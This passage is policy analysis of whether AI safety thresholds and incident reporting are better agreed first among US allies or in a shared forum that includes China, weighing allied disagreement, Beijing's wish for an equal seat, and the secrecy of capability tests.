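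Fort's plan dates from September 2024, and the allies disagree more now than they did then. The US government now seeks American dominance of AI standards and objects to much European regulation. A group of allies might therefore find it harder to agree on a safety threshold than Fort expected.

Starting with allies could also make it harder to bring in China later. Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese officials would probably resist a finished text from a US-led group even if they agreed with most of it.

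The case for a shared forum is therefore stronger for incident reporting, where both governments have already begun to talk and neither can run the system alone. For capability thresholds, the case for starting with allies is stronger, because the tests involve secrets and either side could easily veto them in a shared forum. But an allied threshold would not bind Chinese developers, and competition with them would give American companies a reason to ask for a looser one.
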